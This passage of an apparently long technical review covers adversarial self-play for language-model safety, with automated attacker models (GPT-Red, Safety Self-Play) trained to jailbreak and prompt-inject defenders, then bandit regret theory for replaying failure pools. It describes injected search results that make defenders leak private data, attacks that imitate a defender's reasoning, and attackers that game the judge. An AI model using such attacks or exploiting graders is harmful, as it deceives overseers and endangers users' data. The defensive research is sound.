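The shared model did better in all 24 combinations of base model and attack. (The figure for the shared Vicuna model is uncertain, because the paper gives its ASR for one attack as 10.1% in one table and 5.1% in another. The lower number would make the average 5.7%.)

The two papers contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Separate adapters helped most clearly with writing attacks, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well their separate attacker did. That attacker may have been stronger than the shared one and still have trained a worse defender, because practice at writing attacks could help a model recognise them, and a separate defender never gets that practice.

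With adapters, both roles keep the same frozen base model, whereas two complete models can drift apart. Self-RedTeam trains on both harmless and harmful prompts and uses a yes-or-no classifier. Safety Self-Play uses only harmful goals and a five-point score, and it replays old failures. Replay might make sharing a model between the roles safer, because stored prompts still test the defender if the current attacker gets worse.

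The ablation may also have given each separate model only half as much training as the shared model, which learns from the tokens of both roles. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted for this. Comparing one adapter with two, and one complete model with two, with the same number of updates per model, would help settle the question. These comparisons would also need to test every attacker against the same outside defenders and every defender against the same outside attackers.

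### GPT-Red and its many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system at OpenAI. Its attacker, also called GPT-Red, is a separate model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of defenders. Its reinforcement learning used about as much computing power as that of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. It trained mainly on prompt injection and less on ordinary jailbreaks.

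Each round begins with a task for a defender, such as searching company files. The system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. GPT-Red can try attacks on the defender, see how it responds and revise them before submitting a final version, which is the only one that counts. The system checks that this attack obeys the rules, inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns reward if it resists the attack and completes the original task, so it has no incentive to refuse everything.

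If the attacker first tests its attacks on the current defender, it can adapt them as the defender changes. In Safety Self-Play, the attacker instead writes a single prompt without seeing how the current defender responds. Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker that had no special training and found that revising one attack after each response worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

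They also tested whether the attacker was improving in a smaller self-play experiment. They saved the attacker and defender at intervals and ran the saved attackers against both earlier and later defenders. With few exceptions, later attackers did better against every version of the defender. The attacker's success rate in training rose and fell as the defender learned to resist each new strategy, but these comparisons show that the falls didn't come from a lasting loss of skill.

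Training only the attacker, by contrast, made it good at breaking the one defender it trained against, but worse against others and more likely to repeat the same strategy.

In preliminary experiments, the attacker in self-play with a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow range of attacks too. This qualifies the argument that a steadily improving defender will force the attacker to keep finding new ideas. Liu and colleagues did find that self-play produced attacks 21.8% more diverse than those from training against a fixed defender, but that baseline is very repetitive, so the self-play attacks may still not be diverse enough.

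OpenAI's solution was to use many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen models. Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

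A failure pool of attacks aimed at one defender may contain many versions of the same idea. Attacks aimed at several defenders should be more varied, but a particular model will already resist some of them, so those will be no use for training it.

A varied group of defenders does not prevent attackers from exploiting the judge. In some tasks, a defender was told never to use special symbols, and a program checked its answers. Attackers learned to ask for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use ambiguous cases like this one.

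### Reusing the attacks

Wallace and colleagues also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and ran them on other GPT models, including older ones. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The text was the same each time, so the difference came from the models. Measuring models with replayed attacks avoids the problem of an attacker that changes between tests, but it tests only the attacks in the collection. An attacker that could adapt to a newer model might have succeeded more often against it.

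OpenAI added attacks by GPT-Red to the reinforcement learning of a new production model, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 did not write these attacks, so an update to its weights could change how it answered them without also changing the attacker.

Training usually gives priority to hard cases, but Wallace and colleagues did the reverse in one test. They split the attacks into two halves by how often each succeeded against a defender over several attempts, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some sets of tasks and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs software. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best case.

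So training on weaker attacks can help against stronger ones, which means a defender can learn something useful from attacks that a hardness-based sampler would put last. This doesn't show that weak attacks are the better choice for replay, because OpenAI used the split to create a difficult test and did not compare training on the weaker half with training on the stronger half.

GPT-5.6 also did well when GPT-Red could adapt to it, with less than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeding in prompt-injection scenarios from a 2025 competition. The improvement was especially large for attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning so that it mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

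It is unclear how much of this progress came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks by earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. The smaller self-play experiments are better evidence, because they compared different attackers as sources of training data. Defenders that trained against a self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Those that trained against a fixed attacker did worse, even when that attacker could try out its attacks first.

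The attacker and defenders also come from the same family of models, so they may still share blind spots. Testing against human attacks is a partial check. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition (one apparent success was a grading error), but they wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

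## Regret guarantees when rewards are fixed or drift independently

UCB is popular partly because its regret has a proven limit. That limit doesn't apply to a replay rule modelled on UCB, because the proof requires each arm's average reward to stay the same. Later theorems allow the averages to change, but they prove much weaker limits and assume that the changes don't depend on which arms the program picks. That assumption is false when the program trains on its picks. For a pool of 80 cases, most of these limits are too weak to be useful even if their assumptions hold.

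### Static and dynamic regret

Let μₜ(i) be the average reward of arm i on turn t, and let Iₜ be the arm that the program picks on that turn. Over T turns,

static regret = maxᵢ Σ μₜ(i) − Σ μₜ(Iₜ)

dynamic regret = Σ maxᵢ μₜ(i) − Σ μₜ(Iₜ)

Static regret compares the program with the best single arm in hindsight. Dynamic regret compares it with a player who always knows which arm is currently best. If the arms' average rewards never change, the two regrets are equal.

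Static and dynamic regret can differ a lot when the arms' average rewards change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated three arms over 10,000 turns. The average reward was 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2. For arm 3 it was 0.4, except for 2,000 turns in the middle when it was 0.9. Always playing arm 1 yields a total of 5,000 on average, and so does always playing arm 3. A program that always plays arm 1 therefore has a static regret of zero. Switching to arm 3 for only those 2,000 turns would yield 5,800, so the same program has a dynamic regret of 800.

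Dynamic regret suits replay better, because the hardest case early in training may be an easy one later.

### The UCB1 theorem

The version of UCB with the bonus √(2 ln t / n) is called UCB1. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that its expected regret after T turns is at most

Σ 8 ln T / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δᵢ

where Δᵢ, the gap, is the difference between the best arm's average and arm i's average, and both sums cover the worse arms. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and an arm's expected next reward must always be the same, whatever it has paid so far. The arms don't have to be independent of one another.

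The proof first bounds how far an observed average can be from the true average. On turn t, the chance that an average of n results is too high by more than the bonus is at most 1/t⁴, and so is the chance that it is too low by that much. These chances shrink so quickly that such errors add only a few tries per arm, however long the run.

When neither error occurs, the best arm's index is at least its true average, μ*. UCB1 picks a worse arm i only if that arm's index is at least as high. But arm i's index is at most its true average plus twice its bonus, so a pick requires

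μ* ≤ μᵢ + 2√(2 ln t / n)

which rearranges to

n ≤ 8 ln t / Δᵢ²

UCB1 therefore tries arm i only about 8 ln T / Δᵢ² times. Each try adds Δᵢ to the expected regret, which gives the first term of the theorem. ln T grows slowly, from 9.2 at 10,000 turns to 11.5 at 100,000.

The proof relies on averages becoming more accurate as results accumulate. The index that Wang and colleagues use keeps only the latest result, so the proof would not cover it even if the model never changed.

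### What one change can do

Once an arm's true average moves, the first step of the proof fails. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* that a single change can make ε-greedy lose at least T/8, whatever share of its choices is random. In their example, arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 0 for roughly the first half of the run and 1 after that. Arm 2's average reaches 0.5 only after it has given as many 1s as it earlier gave 0s. Until then, ε-greedy tries it only during random exploration. UCB with its full history can also suffer regret proportional to T after one change.

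Garivier and Moulines found a more general conflict between doing well on fixed rewards and noticing changes. They took a problem with fixed rewards and altered it so that one poor arm became the best for a single stretch of turns. Under mild conditions on how often a policy tries that arm,

(regret with fixed rewards) × (regret with the altered rewards) ≥ constant × T

If the first regret grows like ln T, as UCB1's does, the second must grow at least like T / ln T. No policy can make both grow more slowly than √T.

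Suppose a program tries a poor arm 50 times in 10,000 turns, or once every 200 turns on average. If that arm becomes the best for 200 turns, the program may try it only once in that time. In a replay system, the arm could be a jailbreak that starts working again after the model has learned to refuse it.

Successful replay would produce many falls in reward, and these cause a different delay. In the three-arm simulation, UCB1 quickly detected the rise in arm 3's reward because it had tried the arm so little that the bonus was still large. But after the reward fell back to 0.4, UCB1 took a very long time to return to arm 1.

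Changing rewards remain a problem even for a developer who might settle for any case above some level of hardness, say 0.5, instead of insisting on the hardest. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) studies regret measured against a "good enough" reward. If rewards are fixed and some arm is good enough, this regret can stay below a limit that doesn't grow with T. A single change in rewards generally makes that impossible. With L stretches of constant rewards, the best achievable regret grows like L × ln T.

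### Forgetting old results

A program can adapt faster by giving old results less weight. Discounted UCB multiplies a result's weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, on every turn. For each arm i it calculates

N(i) = Σ γ^(t−s), over the past turns s on which it picked arm i

average(i) = Σ γ^(t−s) × (reward on turn s) / N(i), over the same turns

index(i) = average(i) + 2√(ξ ln n / N(i))

where n is the sum of N over all arms and ξ is a constant. With γ = 0.99, a result from 100 turns ago counts about 37% as much as a new one.

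Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ turns. In the form given by Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, its index is

index(i) = average(i) + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / N(i))

where both the average and the count N(i) cover only those τ turns. In both methods, N(i) falls while the program neglects an arm, so the bonus rises and eventually brings the arm back.

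The length of the window involves a compromise. Garivier and Moulines proved that sliding-window UCB picks an arm while it is not the best at most about

C × T ln τ / τ + τ × J

times, leaving out a small term, where J is the number of jumps in the rewards and C depends on the smallest gap. The first term comes from noise and shrinks as the window gets longer. The second comes from stale results and grows with the window. If the developer knows T and J in advance, the best choice of τ gives a total of order √(J × T ln T).

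In their simulations, both forgetting methods adapted much faster than UCB1. However, the limit above depends on the gaps. Mendelson and Tadmor show that if the gaps can be very small, standard sliding-window UCB has a worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3) even if rewards change at most once, whatever the window length. Other methods achieve regret of roughly √T on the same problems.

Counting jumps also works badly for replay. If training updates the model after every eight replays, 10,000 replays include 1,250 updates, and each one may change every case slightly. Even with a window of eight turns, the staleness term would be 8 × 1,250 = 10,000, which equals the total number of replays.

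### Exp3 and rewards set by an adversary

Another approach makes no assumptions about how rewards change. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, let an adversary choose every arm's reward for every turn before the run begins. Their method, Exp3, gives each arm a weight w and picks arm i with probability

p(i) = (1 − ε) × w(i) / Σ w + ε / K

where K is the number of arms and ε is the share of purely random exploration. It divides the observed reward by p(i), the same correction that Actor-Curator uses, and then multiplies the arm's weight by exp(ε × corrected reward / K). Because every choice involves chance, the adversary can't know in advance which arm Exp3 will pick.

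With a suitable ε, Exp3's expected static regret, which the paper calls "weak regret", is at most 2.63√(T × K ln K). Low static regret can be a poor target for replay. The misgraded thriller prompt from earlier always has a hardness of 1, so it would be the best single arm over the whole run. Exp3 could meet its guarantee by replaying that prompt almost all the time.

### Limits on total drift

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total size of the changes instead of their number. They add up the largest change in any arm's average from each turn to the next, and require that

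Σ maxᵢ |μₜ₊₁(i) − μₜ(i)| ≤ V

V is the variation budget. If 80 cases fall from a hardness of 1 to 0 together, in 100 steps of 0.01, the total variation is 1, but it is 80 if they fall one after another. Many small changes may use less of the budget than a few large ones.

For any V from 1/K to T/K, the smallest dynamic regret that a policy can guarantee is of the order

K^(1/3) × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

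apart from a small factor that depends on K. A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose that a program uses results from the last τ turns, with about τ/K results for each arm. Its averages will typically be off by about √(K/τ), so noise costs about T√(K/τ) over the run. Each change can mislead the program for up to τ turns, so staleness costs about τV. The two costs are equal when

τ = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

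and each then equals the rate above. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, achieve this order by restarting an improved version of UCB every τ turns.

Besbes and colleagues show that no policy can do fundamentally better. They divide the run into batches, and in each batch a randomly chosen arm is slightly better than the rest. The batches are too short for any policy to identify that arm reliably, and nothing learned in one batch helps in the next.

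Their method, Rexp3, restarts Exp3 at regular intervals. Between restarts, Exp3 has low regret relative to the best single arm, and over a short enough interval that arm does nearly as well as switching to whichever arm is currently best. In simulations with two arms and V = 3, regret grew roughly like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

These methods need to know V to choose the right interval or window, but nobody knows in advance how much a training run will change the rewards. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) divide the run into blocks and let Exp3 choose a window length for each block. This removes the need to know V, but regret then grows like V^(1/4) × T^(3/4), which is faster than when V is known. MASTER doesn't need V either, and its regret bound has the best possible order in theory. But *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary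 Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) shows that this bound stays above the largest possible loss until T is unreasonably large. In runs of practical length, MASTER's change detector never triggers, and the method behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

The theorems also require rewards to change independently of the learner. Cheung and colleagues, for example, assume an "oblivious adversary", whose choices don't depend on what the program does. Under that assumption, a case has the same average hardness on turn 500 whether the program has replayed it fifty times or never. But replay is meant to change how hard a case is, which would violate the assumption.

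### Eighty cases and 10,000 replays

Suppose the assumptions held for a defence pool of 80 cases, and the program made 10,000 replays, one per turn. The reward for each replay is the case's hardness.

In an example with fixed rewards, one case has an average hardness of 1 and the other 79 have 0.75, the two values that Safety Self-Play can store. The gap is 0.25, so the main term of the UCB1 limit is 8 × ln(10,000) / 0.25, or about 295, for each of those 79 cases. Over all 79, the limit is about 23,400. The largest possible loss, from never picking the best case in 10,000 replays, is only 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible loss. The limit would fall below the largest possible loss only after about 118,000 replays.

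For drifting rewards, take V = 60. This would be the total variation if 60 of the cases fell from 1 to 0 at different times and the rest stayed the same. The rate is then

80^(1/3) × 60^(1/3) × 10,000^(2/3) ≈ 7,800

out of a possible 10,000, before multiplying by a constant. In the theorem for Rexp3, the constant is about 11.9 and there is an extra factor of (ln K)^(1/3), which brings the limit to about 152,000. With V still at 60, it would take about 35 million replays for this limit to fall below the number of turns.

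These limits cover the worst case and come from proofs that use loose estimates, so a program may still do much better. But with V = 60, no policy can guarantee an expected loss below about 2,400 over the 10,000 turns. Suppose the turns are divided into 61 stretches of about 164 turns. In each stretch, one randomly chosen case has a hardness of 1 and the others have 0. The 60 switches use at most 60 of the variation budget. Even a program that knows when each stretch begins will make 39.5 wrong picks on average before it finds the right case, so it loses about 2,400 over the run.

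Static regret would not show this loss. Even if the same case came up in four stretches, it would yield a total reward of only about 650 over the whole run. Exp3's regret bound here is about 4,900, so a program that collected no reward would still satisfy it.

The example has no noise, so more accurate scores wouldn't help. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates the regret due to noise from the regret due to checking arms that may have improved unnoticed. When V is at least 1, the regret due to checking is of order √(K × V × T), or about 6,900 here, even if every reward is exact. The best arm so far may keep giving the same reward while another overtakes it, and the program can detect this only by trying the other arm.

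This limits what a defender can gain by generating several answers per replay. In Zhang's formula, averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to an eighth and halves the main regret term due to noise under drift, from about 4,900 to 2,500 ignoring constants, but the term for checking stays at 6,900.

### Fewer arms

A program with fewer arms has less to check. Suppose a developer sorts the 80 cases into eight families of ten, such as role play or requests in cipher. The bandit picks a family, and the system then draws a random case from it. The table compares the limits over 10,000 replays, using the same gap and variation budget in both columns.

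| Limit on regret | 80 cases | 8 families |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, fixed rewards with a gap of 0.25 | 23,400 | 2,070 |
| Exp3, compared with the single best arm | 4,900 | 1,070 |
| Drift with V = 60, before constants | 7,800 | 3,600 |
| Drift with V = 60 and no noise, before constants | 6,900 | 2,200 |

The UCB1 limit is now slightly below 2,500, the largest possible loss. Sliding-window UCB also benefits, because it has to try any arm that has no results left in the window. With 80 cases and a window of 131 turns (the τ that balances noise and staleness here), it uses at least 80 of every 131 turns to keep one result per case. With eight families, it needs only eight of those turns to keep one result per family.

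Grouping can also reduce V. When one case in a family of ten falls from 1 to 0, the family's average falls by only 0.1. If the cases fall one at a time, V drops from 60 to 6, and the rate for drifting rewards drops to about 1,700. Even then, the full Rexp3 limit is about 25,500, more than the program could lose.

Families also fit the theorems better because the theorems assume a fixed list of arms, and families last while individual cases enter and leave the failure pool. Treating each of the 80 places in the pool as an arm would keep the list fixed, but replacing a case could then use up as much as 1 of the variation budget. A new case in a family of ten would change the family's average by at most about 0.1.

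A developer could also describe each case by a few features, such as its style and topic, and have the program learn how much each adds to hardness. Cheung and colleagues analyse such bandits. Their limit on regret depends on the number of features instead of the number of arms, because a result for one case also informs the estimates for similar ones. The limit requires hardness to be a weighted sum of the features, which is unlikely to be exactly true of jailbreaks.

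Averaging hardness over a family can hide a dangerous case. A family with nine solved cases and one jailbreak that always works has an average hardness of 0.1. A bandit that chose among families would rarely pick that family, and neglecting the jailbreak would not add to its regret. The developer would need a separate rule for finding such cases within each family.

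## Regret guarantees when replay itself changes the rewards

When replay changes the model, a bad pick can lower the rewards available to every later pick as well as the reward on that turn. Static and dynamic regret leave out this later loss. Policy regret includes it, but guarantees on it are harder to prove.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that ordinary regret is inadequate when rewards react to the learner's choices. They proposed policy regret instead. Let rₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) be the average reward on turn t after the picks i₁ to iₜ, and let I₁, I₂ and so on be the program's actual picks. Then

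dynamic regret = Σ maxᵢ rₜ(I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, i) − Σ rₜ(I₁, …, Iₜ)

policy regret = maxᵢ Σ rₜ(i, …, i) − Σ rₜ(I₁, …, Iₜ)

Dynamic regret changes only the current pick and keeps the history that led up to it. Policy regret replaces the whole history.

For example, a defender has two jailbreaks to learn, both with a hardness of 1, and the reward is the fall in hardness that a replay produces. Case A is a simple role-play prompt, and each replay lowers its hardness by 0.05. Case B is a request in cipher. Its first four replays have no effect, but each later one lowers its hardness by 0.15. A sampler that replays A ten times earns 0.5. Its dynamic regret is zero, because on every turn replaying A earned 0.05 and a first replay of B would have earned nothing. Replaying B ten times would have earned 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, so the sampler's policy regret is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

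This example uses improvement rather than hardness as the reward. If the reward were hardness and the defender never learned anything, the sampler would receive a reward of 1 at every replay and policy regret would be zero. Dynamic regret doesn't reveal this problem because it is calculated with the model's history held fixed.

Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an adversary with unlimited memory. Suppose there are two arms, and picking one of them on the first turn makes every later reward 0, while picking the other makes every later reward 1. The program can't know in advance which arm is which, so it loses about T/2 in reward on average. Its ordinary regret is still close to zero, because after the first turn both arms give the same reward.

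A guarantee is possible if rewards depend only on the last few picks. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes the method, which divides the run into blocks longer than the adversary's memory, m, and plays one arm throughout each block. After the first m turns of a block, the arm pays what it would have paid if the program had always played it. With blocks of τ turns, a rough estimate of the policy regret is

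√(K × T × τ) + m × T / τ

where the first term is the cost of choosing only once per block and the second is the cost of the turns that earlier blocks still affect. For 80 cases, 10,000 replays and a memory of ten replays, the best block length is about 37, and the total is about 8,100 before constants. The largest possible loss is 10,000. The sampler would also have to replay the same jailbreak 37 times in a row.

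A model's weights carry the effects of every update, so no fixed memory length m is strictly long enough. A small m might be approximately right if the model quickly forgets earlier updates, but a defender that lost the benefit of each replay after ten more replays would be of little use.

### Rewards that fall with use

Policy regret isn't always hard to control when rewards depend on past picks. In 2016, Heidari, Kearns and Roth studied arms whose rewards fall with use, and *Rotting Bandits* (2017) extended the idea to noisy rewards. In a rotting bandit, an arm's average reward depends only on how many times the program has picked it, and never rises.

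If the decline in each arm's reward is known in advance, the program should always pick the arm with the highest next reward, as *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) explains. Suppose arm A would give rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on its first three picks, and arm B would give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With four picks, the greedy program collects 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.0. These are the four largest rewards available, so no other schedule could do better.

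If the program doesn't know how rewards will fall but can measure them without noise, it can pick the arm whose last reward was highest. It will play each arm at most once too often, because it then sees the low reward and switches. If all 80 cases start with a hardness of 1 and no replay lowers a case by more than 0.1, its regret is at most 79 × 0.1 = 7.9, however long the run. Safety Self-Play would follow the same rule if it dropped the bonus from its index, so keeping only the latest result makes sense when there is little noise. Noise makes the problem harder, but the 2018 paper shows that regret need not grow much faster than with fixed rewards.

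Rotting bandits model the effect of training directly on a case. They leave out transfer, which lowers the hardness of cases the sampler didn't pick, and forgetting, which raises it. Hardness usually falls with replay, as rotting bandits require, but it is the wrong reward to maximise over a whole run. Improvement is a better reward, but on very hard prompts it can rise before it falls, which breaks the rotting-bandit assumption and may lead a greedy sampler to stop picking those prompts too early.

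*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) lets rewards fall with time as well as with use. Then even a greedy program with access to every current reward can fall short of the best possible total by a share that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. In a 100-turn example, arm A gives a reward of 1 for each of its first 50 picks and nothing afterwards. Arm B gives 0.5 per pick during the first 50 turns and nothing afterwards, however often the program picks it. The greedy program picks A for the first 50 turns and finishes with 50. Picking B for the first 50 turns and then A would give 25 + 50 = 75.

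A program that doesn't know the future can't avoid this kind of loss. A might instead keep giving a reward of 1, and then each early pick of B loses 0.5. The two possibilities look the same throughout the first half, so whatever the program does, it loses at least 12.5 in one of them.

In a replay system, B would be a jailbreak that the defender is about to overcome anyway by training on fresh attacks. With hardness as the reward, the best schedule replays B early, before it becomes easy. A developer would want the opposite, because replaying B helps the defender least.

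New cases also keep arriving in a failure pool. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) models this more closely, with an unlimited supply of new arms. If each pick lowers an arm's reward by at most ϱ, an arm counts as good in the analysis if its reward is within roughly ϱ^(1/3) of the best possible. With ϱ = 0.001, that margin is 0.1, and the program tries an average of 19 bad arms for every good one. The best guarantee, regret of order √T, applies when ϱ is at most of order T^(−3/2), which is one millionth for 10,000 turns. Successful training should lower a jailbreak's hardness much faster than that. The program can also abandon an arm without penalty once its reward has fallen, but an attacker can still use a jailbreak that the sampler has abandoned.

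### Cases that leave the pool

Chakrabarti and colleagues introduced mortal bandits in 2008 for online advertising, where each advert runs for a limited time or number of displays before a new one replaces it. How much testing an arm is worth depends on how long it will last. If arms last 100 turns on average, there is little point in using 80 turns to find out whether one is good. The search also has to be repeated with every new set of arms, so regret keeps growing in proportion to the length of the run.

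Mortal bandits model the turnover in a failure pool but not its cause. An advert expires on schedule or by chance, and the advertiser loses something of value. A jailbreak leaves the pool when the defender answers it safely, which is a result of the sampler's own replays and usually what the developer wanted.

In the sleeping bandits problem, which Kleinberg and colleagues studied in 2010, the list of arms is fixed but only some are available on each turn. The benchmark is a player who ranks all the arms and takes the highest-ranked one available on each turn. This suits the attack pool in Safety Self-Play, where the 5,000 goals never change but only about 80 are in the pool at a time. However, the benchmark player is given the same available arms as the program, whereas in a replay system a different sampler would have evicted different cases and so would have had others to choose from.

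### The Actor-Curator theorem

Gu and colleagues combine drifting rewards with sleeping arms. For an idealised version of Actor-Curator, Gu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where V = Σ maxₓ |uₜ(x) − uₜ₋₁(x)|

and uₜ(x) is the utility of problem x at step t, meaning its estimated contribution to the actor's improvement. The benchmark is the best available problem at each step.

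The utilities in V are those of the actor that the curator has trained, so low regret means that the curator chose well for that actor, not that it produced a better actor than another curriculum would have. In the two-jailbreak example, when a curator replays A ten times, the utility is 0.05 for A and zero for B at every step. V and the curator's regret are both zero, although the other curriculum would have achieved almost twice the improvement.

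The definition of utility is also a problem because it compares the actor's answers before and after an update that depends on which problems the curator selected. The formula is exact only if training on one problem leaves the answers to all others unchanged, but then every unselected problem has a utility of zero. A curator could then select a problem that improves the actor by 0.01, ignore one that would have improved it by 0.1, and have no regret. For the benchmark to be useful, utility has to mean the improvement a problem would produce if selected.

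The idealised curator keeps a table of probabilities and restarts at regular intervals, the best interval depending on V, whereas the real curator is a neural network that never restarts. The theorem also leaves out the regret from forced exploration, which would grow in proportion to T.

In full, the limit is

(3 / 2^(1/3)) × (T² × s × k × ln(1/α) × V)^(1/3)

where the curator selects s problems from k random candidates and α is the smallest probability it may give a problem. In the main experiments, k was 2,048, s was 256, and the largest sets had 30,000 problems, so α could be at most 1/30,000. Over 100 steps, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit is at least 9,000 × V^(1/3). The largest possible loss is 100, so the theorem rules nothing out unless V is below about 1.4 millionths. Most of this looseness seems to come from a factor of s² that the proof doesn't need. Without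 it, the limit would be about 220 × V^(1/3), which is informative for V below about 0.09.

### DUCB-OGD

DUCB-OGD has a more useful benchmark. It trains a model on several data sources, aiming to minimise the loss on the source where the loss is highest. At each step, a sampler picks a source, the system draws a new batch from it, and an optimiser takes one gradient step to reduce the loss on that batch. For a defender, the sources could be families of jailbreaks and the loss could be hardness.

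Let μ(k, θ) be the average loss of source k for a model with weights θ, and let θ* be the model with the lowest possible loss on its worst source. Zang and colleagues define

total regret = Σ maxₖ μ(k, θₜ) − T × maxₖ μ(k, θ*)

If sₜ is the source that the sampler picks at step t, this is at most the sum of two parts:

optimiser regret = Σ [μ(sₜ, θₜ) − μ(sₜ, θ*)]

sampler regret = Σ [maxₖ μ(k, θₜ) − μ(sₜ, θₜ)]

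For example, suppose the current model has a loss of 0.5 on role play and 0.8 on cipher, and θ* has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. If the sampler picks role play, the optimiser regret for that step is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the sampler regret is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Their sum, 0.6, is slightly more than the total regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Sampler regret has the same weakness as the Actor-Curator benchmark, because it evaluates each pick using the model that earlier picks produced. Total regret avoids this by comparing against θ*, whose loss is the same whatever the sampler does. No curriculum can produce a model with a lower worst-source loss than θ*, so a limit on total regret also limits how much any other curriculum could have reduced the worst-source loss over the run. In that sense, it controls policy regret even though the rewards depend on the sampler's picks.

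The sampler is a version of discounted UCB that tracks each source's losses, with the bonus

2C × √(2α ln H / N)

where C is the largest possible loss, α sets the amount of exploration, N is the source's discounted number of results, and H = 1 / (1 − β) for a discount factor β. The system never tests old data again.

The learning rate, η, affects the two parts of regret in opposite ways. For the optimiser, regret is at most of order 1/η + ηT, so very small steps make it learn too slowly. For the sampler, larger steps make old losses go out of date sooner. Each step can change a loss by an amount proportional to η, so the variation budget over the run is of order ηT. Putting V = ηT into the usual rate for drifting rewards gives

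K^(1/3) × (ηT)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) = η^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T

The total is smallest, apart from constants, when 1/η equals this sampler term:

1/η = η^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T, so η = K^(−1/4) × T^(−3/4)

Both terms then equal K^(1/4) × T^(3/4), which is the theorem's rate up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the three terms for 80 sources and 10,000 steps, with constants omitted.

| Learning rate | 1/η | ηT | Sampler term |
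|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, the usual choice of 1/√T | 100 | 100 | 9,300 |
| 0.00033, the balanced choice | 3,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

To get the guarantee, the developer has to train far more slowly than the optimiser alone would require, so that the sampler can keep up. Even then, the average gap between the model's worst-source loss and the best achievable is of order (K/T)^(1/4), or 0.30 in this example. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 13 million steps.

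With the theorem's discount, H is about 890 steps. If the sampler visits 80 sources equally often, each has about 11 recent results. With α = 1 and C = 1, the bonus is then about 2.2. Losses can differ by at most 1, so the sampler would mostly cycle through the sources, as Safety Self-Play does.

Zang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the rate, but it applies to the sum of optimiser and sampler regret. Total regret can be smaller than that sum, so the result doesn't rule out a method with a better guarantee on the worst source.

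The total-regret benchmark also fails if the judge marks every answer in one family as completely unsafe. The worst loss is then 1 for every model, including θ*, so total regret is zero even if the defender learns nothing about the other families.

### Tests of DUCB-OGD

Zang and colleagues tested the method on two to four sources at a time, covering maths, instruction following, coding, puzzles and common-sense questions, but not jailbreaks. They tracked how often the source with the worst smoothed loss or reward changed. On average, it changed 41 times per 1,000 steps in training by imitation, 31 times in training on preferred and rejected answers, and 20 times in GRPO. Individual experiments ranged from 0 to 124. Some of these changes may be noise, since small fluctuations can reverse the order of two sources with almost equal losses. But in one GRPO run, the model did better on pattern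 puzzles than on arithmetic puzzles at first, and worse later. DUCB-OGD soon shifted training to the pattern puzzles, while an Exp3 sampler took longer because it was still counting old results.

The table shows accuracy on the worst source at the end of training. The last column is the best result among the other adaptive or fixed-mixture methods tested in each setting.

| Training | Model | Uniform | DUCB-OGD | Best other method |
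|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| Imitation | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| Preferences | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.3% |
| Preferences | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| GRPO, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | 21.7% |
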